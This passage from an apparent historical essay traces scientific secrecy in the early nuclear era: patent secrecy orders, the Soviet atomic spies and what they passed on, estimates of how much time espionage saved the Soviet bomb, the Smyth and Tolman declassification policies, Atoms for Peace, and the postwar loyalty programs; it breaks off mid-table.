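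The agencies also tied secrecy orders to classification. If a contractor's application contains classified information, granting the patent would publish that information. On damages, they argued that an inventor loses nothing when the government is the only possible customer and does not want the invention.

These arguments are much stronger for contractors than for private inventors, because a contractor usually has a customer with clearance and can go on selling to it. Gross likewise found the clearest harm among small firms and firms without OSRD contracts. But the program he studied covered one patent in 25, while the Patent Office issued about one order for every 5,000 applications between 2005 and 2015. The total harm today is therefore probably far smaller, regardless of how an order affects the person who receives it.

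The latest official count of secrecy orders, for September 2024, exceeds even the 1958 figure. The Patent Office imposed 356 new orders that fiscal year, nearly three times as many as the year before, and the Navy and Air Force sponsored 281 of them. None of the new orders applied to a private inventor, whereas 43 of the 85 new orders in 2018 did. A speaker in the online video *Your patent sucks* has since given unofficial figures of 6,543 orders in total and 18 on private inventors in fiscal 2025.

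## Soviet espionage in the atomic bomb project

Secrecy orders kept inventions out of print, but they could not stop someone who already had the papers from giving them to another government. At least five people with access to the wartime atomic project gave secret material to the Soviet Union. Historians can trace some of it from the Allied laboratories into a Soviet weapon, so this case is unusually good evidence of how much stolen science helped the country that received it.

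### The spies and what they could see

Klaus Fuchs did by far the most damage. He was a German physicist and a Communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis, and he came to New York with the British atomic mission at the end of 1943. He was valuable to Moscow mainly because he had such broad access. According to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff study for Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, he was one of three Britons with complete access to Columbia University's work on gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium. He worked in the theoretical division at Los Alamos from August 1944 until June 1946, then ran theoretical physics at Harwell, the main British atomic laboratory. Carr (2020), in *Oscar Seborer*, points out that few senior researchers knew both how to design the weapon and how to produce the material for it.

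Theodore Hall was a junior physicist at Los Alamos who worked on the plutonium bomb. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant who worked there as a machinist, passed on sketches of parts, a diagram of the bomb, and a list of colleagues who might be willing to spy. When a Soviet official asked him for a mathematical formula, he could not supply it.

Allan Nunn May, a British physicist, worked in Montreal and visited the project's Chicago laboratory three times. He gave a Soviet officer two samples of uranium and wrote a report on everything he knew about atomic energy. He later claimed that most of this was about to be published anyway. The Joint Committee did not believe him, because much of what he had been able to see was still secret in 1951.

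The fifth spy came to light only in 2019, when Klehr and Haynes's *Project SOLO and the Seborers* identified him as Oscar Seborer, an Army technician who had studied electrical engineering. He worked at Oak Ridge and, from December 1944, at Los Alamos. Nobody knows what he passed on. His go-between later told an FBI informant that he had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", but a 1947 message from Soviet intelligence headquarters described his group as hardly used. *The New York Times* suggested in 2020 that he probably knew more than the other Los Alamos spies, but Carr, a historian at Los Alamos, found no support for this in the laboratory's records. Seborer's job gave him access to some of the bomb's electronics, and Carr thinks he would have known nothing about producing plutonium or enriching uranium.

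The case against Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist who had worked on reactors in Canada, is more doubtful. He fled to the Soviet Union in 1950. The Joint Committee ranked him second only to Fuchs, although it had no proof that he had spied before he left. It reasoned that the Soviets now had everything he remembered and his ability as a physicist. If so, they gained know-how that they could not have got from stolen documents.

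### How couriers carried the material

Soviet intelligence already had a network it could use to spy on the atomic bomb project. The historian John Earl Haynes told the Nuclear Museum that the Soviets had set up a large station in their New York consulate and had spent the 1930s mainly stealing industrial secrets.

Harry Gold, an American courier, met Fuchs in New York, Boston and Santa Fe and collected papers and spoken reports. He passed them first to Semen Semenov, an official of the Soviet trading company Amtorg, and from 1944 to Anatoli Yakovlev, the Soviet vice consul. On one trip west Gold also collected material from Greenglass. When he offered to do so again, his superior told him it was not worth the trouble. Greenglass testified that his sister Ethel Rosenberg and her husband Julius had helped recruit him.

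Most of the spies acted from conviction. The Soviets pressed small sums on them, partly to be able to blackmail them later. May took $500, and Greenglass took $850 and later $5,000 to flee the country.

The Soviets used compartmentalization too, and the Joint Committee thought that Fuchs, May and Pontecorvo probably did not know about each other. But the Soviets broke this separation by using Gold as a courier for both Fuchs and Greenglass. Fuchs described Gold to FBI agents in 1950, and Gold led them to Greenglass a few weeks later. Seborer's material instead went through Isidore Needleman, a lawyer for Amtorg, and neither Gold nor Greenglass could identify the Seborers in a picture when the FBI later asked.

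### Why compartmentalization did not stop them

Compartmentalization limited what most participants could reveal. About 200,000 people took part in the American, British and Canadian projects, and the Joint Committee estimated that only a few hundred could have given the Soviets a broad picture of vital secrets. Compartmentalization also limited what Seborer and, to some extent, Greenglass could learn, although Greenglass learned far more than his job required.

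But an adversary needed only a few sources among those few hundred people. Soviet officers sought out May because they already knew that he was both a Communist and an atomic scientist. Fuchs approached them himself. As a member of the scientific staff, he could attend the cross-division meetings that Oppenheimer had allowed. Under a stricter rule he would have learned less, but he would also have been less useful to the project. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division, called him "one of the most valuable men in my division".

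The decision to trust these people therefore mattered more than the rules they worked under. The Army accepted Britain's written assurance that Fuchs was loyal and did not ask what it was based on, because Britain was a sovereign ally. The British had known since 1941 that Gestapo reports named him as a Communist, but they could not verify the reports. He also followed security rules scrupulously, so his behavior at work gave no warning.

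The Joint Committee added that the Army had spread its security effort too thinly. To hide the project's existence from Germany and Japan, the Army had to watch tens of thousands of workers who knew very little, which left fewer investigators to examine the small group who knew much more. The committee concluded that choosing trustworthy people matters more than guarding buildings and documents. The spy cases helped turn this view into much stricter loyalty programs.

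Secrecy could protect a suspected spy. During the war, investigators saw Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the project, meeting an officer of Soviet military intelligence. The historian Harvey Klehr told History.com that officials did not want Hiskey arrested because a trial would have revealed the project. He was never charged with espionage.

### The Venona decrypts

In 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with papers that exposed May. According to Time's *Worse Than Murder*, a notebook in the case contained the name Fuchs, but nobody followed it up for four years.

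American codebreakers eventually found Fuchs through a project later called Venona, which deciphered part of the cable traffic that Soviet intelligence had sent between 1940 and 1948. An internal summary by the Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA, 1950) records that investigators identified the agent with the cover name REST as Fuchs in August 1949. He confessed the following January.

The same summary overstated the FBI's success, claiming that the bureau had identified and arrested every major figure in the atomic spy ring. The government never prosecuted Hall, and the FBI did not suspect Seborer of espionage until an informant reported on Needleman in the mid-1950s. By then Seborer was living in the Soviet bloc.

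Prosecutors could not use the decrypted Soviet cables without revealing that the government had broken the code, so some of the people named in them were never tried. The government did not publish the decrypts until 1995, so Americans argued for more than forty years about the Rosenbergs' guilt without some of the best evidence against Julius. The secrecy also made it easier to believe that the government had framed them. It is hard to say whether the secrecy was justified, because officials had a good reason to protect the codebreaking at first, but that reason weakened as the cables aged.

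### How Kurchatov used the material

Soviet leaders knew about the Allied work early. In September 1941 a spy in London reported that Britain had decided to build a bomb. Moscow also obtained the Maud Report, in which British scientists judged that a bomb was feasible. This intelligence and Flerov's letter preceded Stalin's decision in 1942 to restart nuclear research. Igor Kurchatov became the project's scientific director.

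Kurchatov could read the intelligence reports but could not show them to his colleagues. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of David Holloway's history, he instead proposed promising lines of research and raised ideas in meetings and seminars. Other physicists then investigated the ideas, often without knowing that they came from spies. Kurchatov wrote to a senior official that the material let the project "bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem".

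The Soviet Union had good reasons to repeat the work its spies had reported. Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the reports were a trick to make the country waste money on a hopeless project. Fuchs sent a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, but Kurchatov's deputy, Yuli Khariton, had his team check everything because they could not be sure it was reliable, according to The New York Review of Books. Stolen results are therefore less useful than a laboratory's own, but they still save time, because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it.

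For three years the intelligence had a limited effect because the Soviet project had too little uranium and too few working instruments. Soviet leaders also saw no urgency, even though Fuchs had warned them that the Americans were about to test a bomb and planned to use it on Japan if it worked. Stalin did not tell Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked until after Hiroshima.

Getting uranium and building the industry to process it were bigger obstacles for the Soviets than physics. Gordin explains in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that an organization under General Groves controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo. The Soviets got theirs from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and new deposits in Central Asia, which they mined with prison labor. They also had to build an industry to purify uranium and graphite in a country devastated by war. The CIA estimated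 in 1950 that as many as 460,000 people were working on the Soviet program.

Kurchatov's first reactor started up in December 1946, four years after Fermi's. A larger one began to produce plutonium in mid-1948, and the Soviets tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949. They had completed all four steps that the Corson panel later set out: they had sought the information, obtained it, absorbed it and gained military strength. It is still uncertain how much sooner the Soviets got the bomb because of the spies.

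### How much time the spies saved

Most estimates of the time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project fall between one and three years. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950) reported that Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, thought Fuchs had saved the Soviets one to two years. Flerov gave a similar figure nearly four decades later to the documentary maker Mike Rossiter, whose account appeared in Salon.

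| Who made the estimate | When | Whose spying | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves and Oppenheimer | By 1951 | Fuchs | About 1 year |
| Gordon Dean | 1950 | Fuchs | 1 to 2 years |
| William Laurence, science reporter | By 1951 | Fuchs | 3 to 10 years |
| Joint Committee | 1951 | Fuchs, Pontecorvo, Greenglass and May | At least 18 months |
| Flerov | 1989 | All the spies | 1 to 2 years at most |
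| Carnegie Quarterly, on Holloway's book | 1995 | All the spies | Bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them |

The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. The Americans who made estimates in 1950 and 1951 knew very little about the Soviet program. The Joint Committee supported its figure by asking how far ahead the United States would have been if it had known early in the war what the Soviets knew by the end of 1945. This estimates how much the information would have helped a rich country with plenty of uranium, but it could have helped a poor country with little uranium either more or less.

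Flerov worked in the Soviet program, but he told Rossiter that he had never seen any of the intelligence and could not say what information had saved the time. He also had a motive to give a low figure, because he thought the security services were claiming too much credit for the scientists' work. Rossiter later thought that even two years was a long time, given that the United States had built its bomb in about three.

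Mark Kramer, the director of Cold War studies at Harvard, said espionage helped Soviet scientists "a lot more than they were willing to acknowledge" by steering them away from false leads (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project*, 2019). But Khariton did acknowledge this help after the Cold War, when he wrote that the Soviet people should be deeply grateful to Fuchs.

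Holloway's judgment deserves the most weight, because he used Soviet archives and interviewed people who had worked on the bomb. If the Soviet Union would otherwise have built its first bomb in 1951 or 1952, espionage saved it roughly one and a half to three years. Holloway later told the Nuclear Museum that much of the Russian material became available only after he had finished his book, so his estimate rests on an incomplete record.

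The industrial obstacles also limited how much time the spies could have saved. A description of the bomb could not bring the test forward if the Soviets were still waiting for plutonium. Intelligence could, however, spare them from building unnecessary factories. The United States had built three uranium enrichment plants, each using a different method, and Fuchs had worked on the method that proved best. But the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so this knowledge probably did more for later bombs than for the 1949 test. Laurence's estimate of ten years is very hard to believe, since Soviet physicists were already capable enough in 1941 to have made good progress on their own.

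### What Americans expected

The Soviet test surprised almost everyone in the United States. In the autumn of 1945 Groves gave officials and Congress three forecasts in three months: seven to ten years under normal conditions, then five to twenty, and then fifteen to twenty if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy. Szilard suggested six years. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted about five years, or 1951. In September 1948 the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest date and mid-1953 as the most probable.

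Gordin found that people with more access to secrets tended to predict that the Soviets would take longer to build a bomb, and that these predictions were less accurate. Groves knew how thoroughly he had cornered the uranium supply, which most outside forecasters did not. He also had a low opinion of Soviet engineers. He did not allow for uranium being more common than people thought, or for Stalin's ability to force a ruined economy to put the bomb first. The physicists' predictions were closer, partly by luck, because the problems Groves had named were the ones that slowed the Soviets most.

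Secrecy also made the forecasting harder because classification kept agencies from combining the different pieces of evidence they held. None of the forecasts explicitly allowed for spies, even after May was exposed as a spy in 1946. Gordin thinks that Groves, who knew the most about Soviet espionage, did not consider it at all.

This omission makes Bethe and Seitz's forecast a rough check on the estimates of how much time espionage saved. They expected a Soviet bomb in about 1951 without help from spies, which is close to Holloway's date. The match may be a coincidence. Many forecasters said "five years", and Gordin points out that they often did not say whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile.

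### Did Fuchs help the Soviet hydrogen bomb?

Fuchs also attended a secret conference at Los Alamos in April 1946 on the hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon that uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion. President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue on 31 January 1950, four days after Fuchs confessed. The White House said Truman had not yet heard about the case when he gave the order. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, argue that the case did influence his second order, six weeks later, for an all-out program. Many people came to believe that Fuchs had given Moscow the secret of the hydrogen bomb and that the United States had only narrowly won the race to build it.

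Hirsch and Mathews obtained Bethe's 1952 history of the hydrogen bomb program, which had been partly declassified. Within months of Truman's order, calculations at Los Alamos showed that the design Fuchs knew would not work. The successful American design came in 1951, years after he had left. If the Soviets had relied on his information, Bethe wrote, "it must have led to the same failure". Bethe was defending Los Alamos against the charge that it had worked too slowly, so he was not a neutral witness. But his claim that the early design failed rests on calculations by other physicists, and Edward Teller, who had championed the design, later agreed that it was wrong.

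Holloway found that the ideas Fuchs reported from the conference were misleading, and he found no evidence of later leaks. A Soviet group worked out a hydrogen bomb design that a second group judged unworkable. The physicist Andrei Sakharov then proposed a different design, which the Soviets tested in August 1953. It did not use the American principle. Rossiter nevertheless maintains that Fuchs helped the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union develop hydrogen bombs. A flawed design might have encouraged Soviet scientists to take the subject seriously, but there is little sign that it helped them find one that worked.

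Hirsch and Mathews suspect that the Soviets learned a key feature of the hydrogen bomb from the fallout of the first American test, in November 1952. The fallout drifted far beyond the test site, and a skilled laboratory could have worked out the feature from it. The Soviets tested a bomb with a similar design three years later, and Bethe agreed that this was about how long it would have taken them to use the clue. The British learned from the debris of that Soviet test in much the same way. This evidence makes the theory plausible but does not prove it. Vannevar Bush and Oppenheimer had both worried before the 1952 test that it would help the Soviets, and Bush had urged the government to postpone it. At Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954, his opposition to the test became part of the case against him.

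## Declassifying atomic science, from the Smyth report to Atoms for Peace

Fallout from the American hydrogen bomb test of 1952 gave information to anyone who could collect it, but the bombing of Hiroshima had already given away something bigger by showing that an atomic bomb worked. General Groves told a House committee in October 1945 that "the big secret" was the fact that the bomb went off. His project had spent almost $2 billion and about three years without knowing whether it would. Harold Urey, who had run much of the enrichment work, likewise told senators later that year that the Americans had tried many lines of research and discarded a lot of them, whereas any country starting now could be confident that a bomb was possible. Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* counts Hiroshima as the first declassification of atomic information, Nagasaki as the second and the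 Smyth Report as the third.

### How officials chose what to publish

Officials had been preparing to explain the bomb since early 1944, according to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a history by the Department of Energy's technical information office (OSTI). Groves asked Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist, to write an account of the project. President Truman and James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, approved it. The War Department released it on 11 or 12 August 1945 (sources differ), before Japan surrendered. Princeton University Press published it as a book in September, and the Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* reports that the first 60,000 copies sold out on the day of publication.

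Smyth and Richard Tolman, a Caltech scientist who advised Groves, drew up the tests for what could go in. There were three pairs:

1. The information was important for a reasonable understanding of the project, or it was of real scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
2. Competent scientists generally knew it already, or they could deduce it from what they knew and from the fact that the project had succeeded.
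3. It had no real bearing on making bombs, or a team of 15, with no more than five senior members, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

Quist says that an item had to pass at least one test in each pair. But the wording he quotes joins the second and third pairs with "or", which would allow much more to be published. Suppose only the project knew a certain fact, and a college laboratory would need eight months of experiments to find it. That fact would fail under Quist's reading, because nobody could deduce it, but could be published under the wording he quotes. Either way, the report left out how to construct the bomb itself.

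Officials had several reasons for publishing the Smyth Report. They wanted to credit the people and organizations involved, and they thought citizens needed the facts to make sensible decisions about atomic energy. In the preface, Smyth said he was writing for engineers and scientists, who could explain the new weapon to everyone else.

They also argued that releasing some facts would protect the rest. Once a bomb had been dropped, reporters and politicians would press for details, and project workers would be eager to supply them. If the government published nothing, each worker would have to decide alone what was harmless. The report gave them all the same limit. In his foreword, Groves told readers not to ask for more and threatened severe penalties under the Espionage Act for anyone who disclosed or obtained more without permission. The physicist Frank von Hippel, in *Smyth’s Report Drew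 Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, likewise says the report was meant to show project workers and journalists where the limits of secrecy were. Chadwick had been uneasy about publication but came to think it might be necessary to keep the essential facts secure.

The Smyth report's choice of subjects also gave secrets some protection. Wellerstein, whose argument Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues summarize, argues that the report focused on high-level administrative decisions and basic physics. It kept the work of the chemists, metallurgists and engineers, which officials most wanted to hide, in the background.

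### What the Soviet Union got from it

David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, called the Smyth report a serious, though authorized, breach of security. Eisenhower later complained, knowing that Smyth was in the room, that it gave away "too many details, to no useful purpose".

Szilard objected more specifically that the report "clearly indicates the road along which any other nations will have to travel". He reckoned that the United States revealed half of the bomb's scientific secrets by using it and half of the remainder by publishing the Smyth Report, which left only engineering know-how. Groves had withheld the details but released the outline, and Szilard's point was that a country could use the outline to work out which details to look for.

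The Soviets published a Russian translation of the Smyth report in 1946, and their bomb designers studied it. In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish compared the translation with the American editions. A sentence in the Army's August 1945 version mentioned that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect, in which fission products interfere with the chain reaction, had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford from working. Someone cut that sentence from the Princeton edition. The Russian translation mostly followed the Princeton edition, but it included the missing sentence. Kramish concluded that at least one Soviet technical reader had gone through the text in great detail. The cut had failed to keep the information from the Soviets, and may well have drawn their attention to it.

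It is hard to say how far the Smyth report advanced the Soviet bomb. Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues (2011), in *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race*, say that it showed the Soviets the scope and general direction of a successful program. But Barton Bernstein, one of the contributors, thinks the size of the effect is still unclear, because so much about the Soviet project remains unknown. While deciding whether to consent to publication, Chadwick guessed that the report would save a foreign government no more than three months, but he could not have known how much information the Soviets already had.

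Three months is still a believable figure for the Soviet Union, because Fuchs had already described the plutonium bomb in June 1945 in far more detail than Smyth was allowed to. The report may have been most useful because anyone on the Soviet project could read it, whereas only Kurchatov and Beria saw all of the stolen material. It also gave Soviet officials an independent check on spy reports that Beria suspected were a trick. Countries without spies in Los Alamos had more to learn from the report. Quist thinks it was probably the most valuable information for would-be nuclear powers that the United States ever released.

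The claim that publication protected the remaining secrets is hard to test. The worst leaks came from spies, who would have ignored any published limit. The claim is more convincing when applied to the thousands of honest employees who wanted to know what they could say.

### The Tolman committee

The Smyth Report did not satisfy the scientists, who wanted to publish their own work, or the project's contractors, who wanted the Army to declassify their wartime reports. On 2 November 1945 Groves appointed a committee to draft a policy. Tolman chaired it, and the other members had run most of the project's technical work:

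- Robert Bacher, an expert on the weapon itself
- Arthur Compton, who headed the plutonium work
- Ernest Lawrence, who headed electromagnetic enrichment
- J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos
- Frank Spedding, who had overseen the production of uranium metal
- Harold Urey, who headed the other enrichment methods

All of them except Compton met in Pasadena on 13 and 14 November, and the committee sent Groves its first report on the 17th.

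The committee did not believe that hiding scientific information could add to American security in the long run. If war was likely within five or ten years, it saw good reasons for close control. But it thought the same control would "weaken us disastrously for the future", perhaps twenty years on. On this view, the right amount of secrecy depended on how likely war was, which physicists had no special expertise to judge.

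It listed eight reasons for releasing information and three for withholding it. Six of the eight concerned progress in science or technology, whether general, civilian nuclear or military nuclear, so the benefit to American weapons work counted in favor of publication. The other two were that outsiders already substantially knew the information, and that they could easily get it through theory or minor experiments. The reasons for withholding were harm to military security, to the American position in international talks, and to the government's patents. The committee considered adding "information that cannot be kept secret" to the reasons for release but decided it was not a proper criterion.

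It then sorted the project's subjects into three classes.

| Class | What it covered | Examples | When to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Basic science with little direct bearing on weapons or their materials | Fluorine chemistry, elementary reactor theory, most medical research | Immediately |
| II | Knowledge of wide value that also bore directly on weapons or their materials | Nuclear properties of critical isotopes, operation of production plants, theories of weapon efficiency | Depending on the outlook for war |
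| III | Information of immediate military use and little scientific value | Weapon design, stockpiles, production figures | After a real reduction in the threat of atomic war |

### A nuclear constant under the criteria

John Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who later reviewed documents under this system, described some of the hard cases in 1950. One was a nuclear constant, a measured number such as how readily an isotope absorbs neutrons. The carbon value that Columbia withheld in 1940 was one such constant. A constant could be a hard case if physicists had published a value before the war that was accurate to about 10 percent, and the project had since measured it to 2 percent.

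Several of the criteria favor release. A better number would help physicists, especially the designers of civilian reactors, and a rough version was already in print. It is less clear whether the criterion about minor experiments favors release. A foreign laboratory might be able to repeat the measurement, but only with enough of the isotope, and plutonium, for example, was not available outside the project.

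Military security counted against release, since a rival could use the better number to design a reactor or a weapon. If the paper came from a project laboratory, a rival might also take the number as the one the Americans officially accepted, and learn what the laboratory was interested in. Manley countered that a competent rival would recognize how useful a number was no matter who published it.

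The committee put measurements of isotopes critical to the bomb in Class II, and their release date depended on the outlook for war. From 1948, a laboratory director could release measurements for most elements lighter than thorium without sending them for review.

Reviewers also disagreed about whether putting scattered facts into one volume did more damage than releasing them separately. Some thought it did, but Manley answered that any reasonably active competitor would collect the facts for itself.

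### The declassification guide

Truman approved the committee's policy, and the Army issued a declassification guide on 30 March 1946. The guide was secret, because a full list of what to protect would have given an overall picture of the project. Reviewers therefore received only the version for their field. The director of the organization that produced a document checked it first, then an expert called a "responsible reviewer" did, and an office at Oak Ridge made the final decision.

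At first the Army refused to release anything that the guide did not list as unclassified. Manley complained in July 1946 that this could work only if the guide covered every possible point, and the Army agreed to let reviewers use their judgment. The following month he and three other senior reviewers told Groves that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information". They thought that trying to keep them secret, even for a year or two, was bad for the country.

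The office had declassified about 500 documents by the end of 1946. OSTI notes that many scientists outside the project dismissed this as insignificant, although the reviewers had spent much of their time preparing the guides.

### The 1946 act makes secrecy the default

Information is ordinarily unclassified until an official classifies it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 reversed this for a category it called Restricted Data, which was secret until the government released it. The Manhattan Project had already treated its own information this way, but Congress turned the wartime practice into a peacetime law that also applied to people who had never worked for the project. No court ruled on this "born secret" doctrine until the *Progressive* case in 1979.

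The change mattered because, under the act, a fact that nobody had reviewed stayed secret. To release it, the five commissioners had to determine that publication would not adversely affect "the common defense and security". Quist reports that the Commission's second director of classification found this conclusion hard to reach. Almost any technical fact might help an adversary a little, and the test did not include benefits that might outweigh the harm.

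The same section of the act required the Commission to encourage the free exchange of ideas that science needs, and the Commission tried to do both. It kept the Tolman system, and in 1947 about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed some 1,200 documents and recommended releasing more than 1,000 of them. The high approval rate is reassuring, but it also means that reviewers spent most of their effort on documents that turned out to be harmless.

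The Tolman committee had assumed that work with no direct link to atomic energy would stay free of secrecy rules. Manley blamed a "postwar fear psychosis" for the belief that anything to do with the atom had to be secret. The Commission did not formally recognize until September 1948 that some research in its laboratories was unclassified from the start. This relieved much of the pressure. The Commission's laboratories released 1,250 papers in 1949, 60 percent of them without going through the central office.

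The Department of Energy later said that the government had declassified all of its basic atomic science by 1953. For basic science, then, the main harm from secrecy was a delay of up to about eight years after the war, and companies that wanted to build power reactors waited longer.

General articles could be harder to clear than technical papers. Manley described the review that an employee's article on the hydrogen bomb might face, even if the author had carefully left out everything secret. It could go through about ten offices and divisions of the Commission, then the commissioners, committees of Congress and the military, the State Department and finally the President. He thought the article might be distorted by the end, if it was released at all.

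Officials also used secrecy for purposes unrelated to security. In 1947 and 1948, Atomic Energy Commission officials told their classification staff not to release documents about radiation experiments on human subjects, partly because they were concerned about public relations and lawsuits. A federal advisory committee exposed this in 1995.

### What the act did to cooperation with Britain

The act barred any exchange with other nations on the industrial use of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place. The ban applied even to Britain and Canada, which had contributed scientists to the wartime project.

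The United States, Britain and Canada still cooperated on what to declassify, since each could publish secrets that belonged to all three. Britain and Canada adopted the American guide, and from November 1947 officials from the three governments met about once a year to keep their rules the same. Britain therefore had a say in what the Americans published, even though the act limited what it could learn from them in private.

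In December 1947 the three governments discussed exchanging more information and how to divide uranium ore. The Commission did not tell the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy about the technical exchange until the summer of 1948. Members of Congress and at least one commissioner then objected because the act probably prohibited it. Talks resumed in September 1949. On 2 February 1950 the Commission learned that Fuchs, by then a leading figure in the British program, was a Soviet spy, and the exchange shrank drastically.

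The Soviet Union already had much of the wartime work that the act kept from Britain, because Fuchs had helped to create it and had passed it on. But he was still working at Harwell in 1950, and the less the Americans had told the British since the war, the less he could have learned there.

Congress relaxed the ban a little in October 1951 with *Public Law 235*, which allowed the Commission to give certain Restricted Data to other nations if the President made the necessary determination and the Joint Committee was told.

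### Eisenhower's speech and the 1954 act

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations General Assembly that governments with nuclear material contribute some of it to an international agency, which would make it available for electricity, agriculture and medicine. This began the Atoms for Peace program. The Soviet Union already had the bomb, so keeping reactor technology secret from it achieved less than before.

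The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which became law on 30 August, kept Restricted Data secret until officials released it, but made release easier by allowing it when it posed no "undue risk". Officials could now accept a small risk in return for a large benefit, which the 1946 test had not clearly allowed. Congress also added industrial progress and public understanding to the reasons for sharing information.

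The new L clearance may have been the most useful change for industry. It let company engineers see confidential material after only a check of government records. The Atomic Energy Act still banned exchanging Restricted Data with foreign governments, except through cooperation that it specifically authorized (U.S. Congress, *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended*).

### The Geneva conference and the document reviews

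In October 1954 American, British and Canadian officials met at Harwell and agreed to release or downgrade much of their information on civilian reactors. The decision came in time for the first International Conference on the Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy, which the United Nations held in Geneva from 8 to 20 August 1955. Much of the technical information the Americans presented there was public only because of the Harwell agreement. Quist reports that the Commission reviewed about 11,000 documents for the conference, though it may not have released all of them.

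A larger review ran from April 1955 to February 1956 at Oak Ridge, where 35 scientists and engineers went through secret reports that might be useful to industry. The Commission repeated the review in 1957 under looser rules, with about 80 reviewers, most of whom stayed for a week or two.

| Review | Secret reports examined | Declassified | Downgraded to confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1955 to February 1956 | 30,773 | 10,916 (35%) | 8,574 (28%) |
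| From February 1957 | 18,677 | 9,076 (49%) | 5,297 (28%) |

Each of these reviews released many times more documents than the Army's office had in 1946. Fusion research was released in 1958. According to the Department of Energy, all information on civilian nuclear power was public by 1959.

Declassification clearly helped civilian research and industry. A company cannot sensibly design a nuclear power station if most of its engineers are not allowed to read about reactors, and a university cannot teach nuclear engineering from secret reports. How much they gained is less certain, because the number of declassified documents does not show how many people read them or what they built as a result.

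### Did Atoms for Peace spread weapons capability?

Releasing reactor technology is difficult because so much of it is dual-use. A uranium reactor produces plutonium in its fuel. Chemists can dissolve the spent fuel and separate out the plutonium, a step called reprocessing. The plutonium can then go into new reactor fuel or, if suitable, into a bomb.

By early 1957 the Commission had declassified almost all the basic chemistry and practical technology of reprocessing, except for details specific to its production and military reactors. By January 1960 nearly everything about isolating and handling plutonium was public too. Quist points out that this helped anyone who wanted plutonium for weapons. He ranks the reprocessing releases, along with the Smyth Report, among the most significant the government ever made.

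How the Commission judged releases helps to explain this. In 1950 it had decided to judge doubtful cases by whether the information would help the American program more than a potential enemy's. Publishing the chemistry of reprocessing gave the Soviet Union little help, because it had been making plutonium since 1948. The criterion worked much less well for a country that was neither an enemy nor a nuclear power. A Federation of American Scientists table compares the criteria that officials used at different dates. The Tolman committee's three reasons for withholding information did not mention the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, while the Commission's 1974 criteria include whether a release would help other nations develop them.

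India is the usual example of how sharing atomic science helped weapons spread. It tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A declassified report could not have provided the reactor or India's large staff of trained scientists. Atoms for Peace supplied reactors and training to many countries, and these probably did more than the reports to make them capable of building weapons.

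Weapon design and the main methods of enriching uranium stayed secret. These methods included the gas centrifuge, for which the Commission adopted a classification guide in 1960. The charge therefore applies mainly to the plutonium route. A Department of Energy review concluded in 1997 that classification can delay a country's first nuclear weapon but cannot prevent it. If that is right, publishing the chemistry of reprocessing saved some governments time and money on a process they could have worked out themselves.

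A delay can still be worthwhile. Officials who had kept a fact secret could release it a year later, but the Atomic Energy Act gave them no general power to reclassify Restricted Data that they had properly declassified. The 1997 review recommended giving them that power, as had an earlier study that the department began in 1990. By then the reprocessing papers had been in foreign libraries for more than thirty years.

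## Loyalty and security checks on scientists

Locking up a scientist's papers doesn't secure what the scientist knows, so a government also has to decide whom to trust. During the war the Army did this case by case. *A Study of the Federal Industrial Personnel Security Programs* (Young 1965) describes how the Army dismissed or transferred people it doubted, without any review. It also cleared many doubtful people as calculated risks, because so few scientists could do the work, and kept some of them under surveillance. The formal programs that followed gave the accused more rights but left officials much less room to take such risks.

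### The loyalty orders

President Truman signed Executive Order 9835 in March 1947. It covered every civilian employee of the executive branch, including those whose jobs didn't involve secrets. Agencies sent the names of their staff to the FBI, which checked them against its files. For new applicants, investigators also consulted schools, former employers, local police and the files of the House Committee on Un-American Activities. Any derogatory information about an applicant's loyalty led to a full field investigation, in which agents interviewed people who knew the applicant. Truman later said that the FBI opened these investigations on derogatory allegations "whether or not true". The investigations were meant to establish whether the allegations were true.

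If the agency brought charges, it had to state them in as much detail as it thought security allowed. The employee could reply in writing and appear with a lawyer and witnesses before a board of at least three people from the agency. An employee who lost could appeal to the head of the agency and then to a Loyalty Review Board, which could only give advice. The FBI could withhold its informants' names even from the agency, so an accuser might be unknown to both the employee and the board.

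The evidence could include "sympathetic association" with any group that the Attorney General had listed as subversive. *A Culture of Secrecy*, part of the 1997 report of a federal commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, notes that the list published in March 1948 had 71 organizations and 11 schools. The regulation containing the list acknowledged that many of their members might be loyal.

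Truman changed the standard of proof in 1951 with *Executive Order 10241*, and President Eisenhower replaced the whole program with *Executive Order 10450* (1953).

| Year | The government could refuse or remove someone if |
|---|---|
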